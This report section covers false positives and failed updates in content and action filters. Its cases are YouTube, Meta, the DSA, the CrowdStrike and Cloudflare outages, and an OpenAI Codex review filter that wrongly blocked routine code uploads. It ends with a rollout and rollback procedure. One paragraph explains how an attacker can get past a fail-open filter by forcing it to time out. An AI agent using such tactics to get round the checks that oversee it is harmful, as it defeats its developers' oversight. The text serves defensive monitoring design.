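Content moderation provides the best public evidence of what happens when a company lets an imprecise filter act alone on a large scale. On YouTube, software normally flags videos and people review many of the flags. Each quarter, the reviewers clear millions of flagged videos that broke no rules.

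In March 2020, the pandemic sent many of those reviewers home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check or let the software remove more videos without review. YouTube chose the second option and knowingly accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

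The table combines YouTube's percentages with counts from Tubefilter (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | 6.1 million (5.6 million in TheWrap) | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

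To limit the harm to uploaders, YouTube added staff to handle appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules.

By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, had told the *Financial Times* that reducing human oversight led to a jump in removals. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the newspaper as reporting that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules. Mohan said people were especially needed for nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Software still accounted for most removals, so the reversal was only partial.

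### What appeals can measure

People appealed fewer than 3% of removals in the second quarter, and half of those appeals succeeded. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, so at least that share were mistakes if reviewers decided the appeals correctly. The success rate of appeals can't be applied to all removals, because people may be more likely to appeal when a removal was a mistake.

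Let s be the share of removals that were mistakes and r the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose that someone whose video was wrongly removed is k times as likely to appeal as someone whose video really broke the rules. Then, if reviewers decide every appeal correctly:

r / (1 − r) = k × s / (1 − s)

YouTube's figures give r, but nobody outside the company can calculate k. The table uses invented values of k to show how much the answer depends on it.

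| k (invented) | Mistaken removals, January–March | Mistaken removals, April–June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 3% | 9% |
| 30 | 1% | 3% |

People are presumably more likely to appeal when they think they did nothing wrong, so k is probably above 1 and the success rate overstates the share of mistakes. But even then few people appeal, so the number of successful appeals understates the number of mistakes. Many people have little reason to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views.

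The change in the success rate is more informative than its level. For every value of k in the table, the share of mistakes at least doubles between the two quarters. This holds only if k stayed the same, and YouTube's decision on strikes may have changed it by giving people less reason to appeal.

Appeals would be an even worse measure of false positives for an AI agent, because many users work around a false block or never notice it. The people who appeal are likely to be those whose work stopped completely. Their appeals help a developer correct individual mistakes and find kinds of work that the filter misjudges, but to estimate how often flags are wrong, the developer should label a random sample of them.

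Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers use the company's policies to label samples of removed posts in several languages. Two reviewers may judge the same post, with a third settling disagreements. Sampling covers removals that nobody appealed, but it can't reveal harmful posts that Meta failed to remove.

### Meta's higher bar for removal

In December 2024, Meta removed millions of posts a day and estimated that 10% to 20% of these removals might have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. In January 2025, it announced that its automated searches would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that it would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe ones.

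Meta also audited its automated systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes so it could work on them. It raised the thresholds of others, gave some classifiers more information, and in some cases required several reviews before a removal.

By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% on a weekly basis. Meta then published global precision figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and the latest are in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta tracks harmful content by its prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. The table covers violent and graphic content on Facebook, the category with the clearest increase.

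| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals (December estimate) | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | US mistakes halved | About 0.09% |
| July–September 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | Steady, apart from the brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
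| April–June 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Prevalence in this category roughly tripled, but it isn't clear how much of the rise came from removing less. Meta attributed the early 2025 increase partly to its work on reducing mistakes and partly to people sharing more of this content. In the third quarter, it changed how reviewers label the samples, and it says this change explains most of that quarter's increase. It attributed the rise in 2026 to real-world events. Most other categories stayed about the same, and nudity on Facebook fell in 2026 after Meta used language models to find posts its older systems had missed.

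Changing the labeling rules made it much harder to tell whether the new policy had let more harm through. A developer who has to change such rules can relabel an old sample under the new ones to see how much of the change in measured harm comes from the labels alone.

The 75% reduction in mistakes may also overstate how much more accurate Meta's filters became, because Meta removed less content in many policy areas, and removing less reduces the number of mistakes even if precision stays the same. The share of removals that were mistakes fell by a smaller proportion, from 10–20% to about 8–9%, although the first figure excludes spam attacks and the later figures may cover different removals.

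SMEX, a digital rights organization, objects to relying on users' reports. It argues that these reports are generally less reliable than automated enforcement because people judge content differently and use the reporting tools inconsistently. The objection is even stronger for agents, because reporting a harmful post early can limit the damage, whereas people can report a deleted database only after the harm is done.

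### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union requires companies to publish some of these figures. Under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, providers that moderate users' content must publish yearly reports that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The reports must also state how many complaints the providers received and how many decisions they reversed. Most small companies are exempt. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

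The breakdown by language matters because a classifier that works well in English may be much worse in Maltese, which an average would hide. The developer of a coding agent could usefully publish a similar breakdown by type of work.

An "error rate" can be a share of removals or a share of all posts, and the two can differ greatly. In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of Meta's removals was a mistake, but fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts was wrongly removed. The first figure reflects precision, and the second is close to a false positive rate. Both figures are global and include decisions by human reviewers, so neither measures the accuracy of Meta's automated systems in the EU. Meta now publishes its own reports twice a year to match the timing of those the Act requires.

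### When an update breaks the filter

An update to a filter can do more damage than gradual drift. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for its Auto-review filter. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the filter then began treating ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. Four days later, OpenAI restored the previous policy, request format and tool behavior.

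Vaughan correctly argues that no set of tests can guarantee that new instructions for a language model will only improve its decisions. But testing on a fixed set of harmless actions would probably have exposed a mistake this common, since uploading code to a private repository is a routine part of programming.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules for Falcon, its software that monitors customers' computers for attacks, and the rules crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew them after 78 minutes. By then they had crashed millions of devices (The Hacker News, 2024). Withdrawing the rules didn't repair those machines, many of which crashed again whenever they restarted. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by July 29.

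CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The template for the rules defined 21, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to look it up. One of the new rules required a particular value, and the software crashed when it tried to read an input that didn't exist. CrowdStrike's automated check passed the rule because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

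CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent detection rules to everyone at once to respond quickly to new attacks. Four earlier sets of rules based on the same template had worked, which added to its confidence.

After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing rules to larger and larger groups of machines, collecting data at each step before going further. It gave customers control over when and where they receive the rules, and hired two outside companies to review the code. Its analysis lists crashes and sudden increases in false positives among the problems that staged release should contain.

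Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file the bot classifier uses. The file grew past the limit of 200 features, and the software that reads it failed. Websites across the network returned errors for about three hours. Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

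On an older version of the software, the same file caused false positives instead of errors. The software gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers' rules for blocking bots also blocked real visitors.

Cloudflare took most of that time to find the cause. Its system generated the file every five minutes, and at first some copies were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, and staff suspected an attack. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but the team didn't focus on restoring the old file until 13:37. It deployed a working file at 14:30. A rule that automatically restored the last good version when errors rose could have avoided much of the delay, since it wouldn't have required anyone to understand the cause first.

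**Cloudflare, December 2025.** Less than three weeks later, an attempt to turn off an internal tool caused another outage. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes how staff were gradually releasing a change to protect websites from a newly discovered vulnerability. The tool, which was used to test new filter rules, didn't support the change, so staff turned it off with a kill switch. That command went through a system that reaches every server within seconds.

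Cloudflare had never used the kill switch on a rule of that type, and doing so exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The error affected about 28% of the company's web traffic for 25 minutes. The company had started work on safer releases after the November outage but hadn't finished.

Cloudflare (2026), in *Code Orange: Fail Small is complete*, reports that most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with automatic monitoring and rollback. On one of its main systems, updates reach customers on the free plan first. More than 200 staff practiced emergency procedures in April 2026. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

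### What a broken filter should do

When a filter can't return a decision, operators can keep using the last version that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". This is usually the best choice after a bad update, though the old version may not protect against a recent attack. It doesn't help if the servers that run the filter are down. The other options are to let everything through (fail open) or block everything (fail closed).

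When Cloudflare has no working file for its bot classifier, it now fails open, because its customers would rather admit some bots than have their websites go down. Codex, by contrast, denies an action if the review times out (Vaughan, 2026, *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*).

The base rate gives a rough way to decide whether a filter should fail closed. In the invented traffic used throughout this report, 100 of every million actions are dangerous. A filter that fails closed therefore blocks about 10,000 harmless actions for each dangerous one, compared with 48 when it is working. Failing closed is worthwhile only if the average dangerous action does more harm than 10,000 false blocks. Accidental deletions in ordinary coding usually do much less harm than that, but help with a biological weapon would do far more.

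An attacker can reliably get around a filter that fails open, meaning it allows actions when it isn't working, if they can make it fail, for example by sending a file so large that the check times out. A developer can reduce this problem by deciding separately for each kind of action what the agent does when the filter fails. During an outage, the agent could continue to read files and run tests, ask the user before deleting anything, and stop sending data to outside addresses.

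### Releasing and withdrawing updates

These failures suggest the following procedure, which applies to new instructions, thresholds and lists as well as to new classifiers.

1. Save everything that affects the filter's decisions as a single version, including the format of its input, and keep the last good version ready to restore.
2. Run the new version on fixed sets of harmless and dangerous cases. Add a case to these sets after every serious mistake.
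3. Release it to the developer's own staff, then to perhaps 1% of sessions, then to larger groups. Assign whole sessions, not single actions.
4. Set limits beforehand that stop the release and restore the old version automatically.
5. Decide in advance how the filter should fail for each kind of action, and test that it does.
6. Rehearse the rollback and the kill switch on every type of rule, and release the command gradually unless the emergency is worse than a possible mistake.
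7. Tell affected users what happened and what they need to check.

Suppose agents take a million actions a day, the filter normally flags about 4,080 of them, and a new version goes to 1% of sessions. Those sessions should produce about 41 flags a day. If flags are independent, a rule that stops the release above 60 flags a day would stop a normal version by chance about one day in 500, and would catch a version that flags twice as many actions about 99% of the time. In a day, that faulty version would cause about 40 extra false blocks, compared with about 4,000 if it ran in every session. Because real flags cluster, the developer should set the limit from past variation between groups of sessions. A second rule that stops the release below a minimum, here about 22 flags, would catch a version that has nearly stopped working.

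The same small group provides almost no information about misses. It would contain about one dangerous action a day, so a version that missed twice as many would look normal for weeks. The fixed set of dangerous cases in step 2 has to catch such a version before release.

Urgent updates are harder to stage because, in the same example, 1% of sessions would produce fewer than two flags an hour, too few to judge a new version. The developer could start with 10% for an hour, which would produce about 17 flags. Crashes show up much sooner, so even a ten-minute pause might have spared most of CrowdStrike's customers. The first group should also include some customers with unusual tools. Starting with free users, as Cloudflare does, protects the customers who depend most on the service, but may not reveal problems that occur only in large companies' systems.

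Sometimes the previous version isn't good enough to restore either. The developer can then turn off the failing part, as Meta did, and run it only in shadow mode while working on a replacement. For a coding agent, this may mean going back to manual approval for some actions. If the filter guards against catastrophic misuse, the developer may have to withdraw the model too.

After a run of false blocks, users need to know which actions to retry, and the developer should undo any consequences, such as account restrictions or a switch to a weaker model. If the filter let everything through, users need to know exactly when, so they can check what their agents did without protection. Cloudflare now posts updates at fixed intervals during an outage, such as every 30 or 60 minutes, even when it has nothing new to report.
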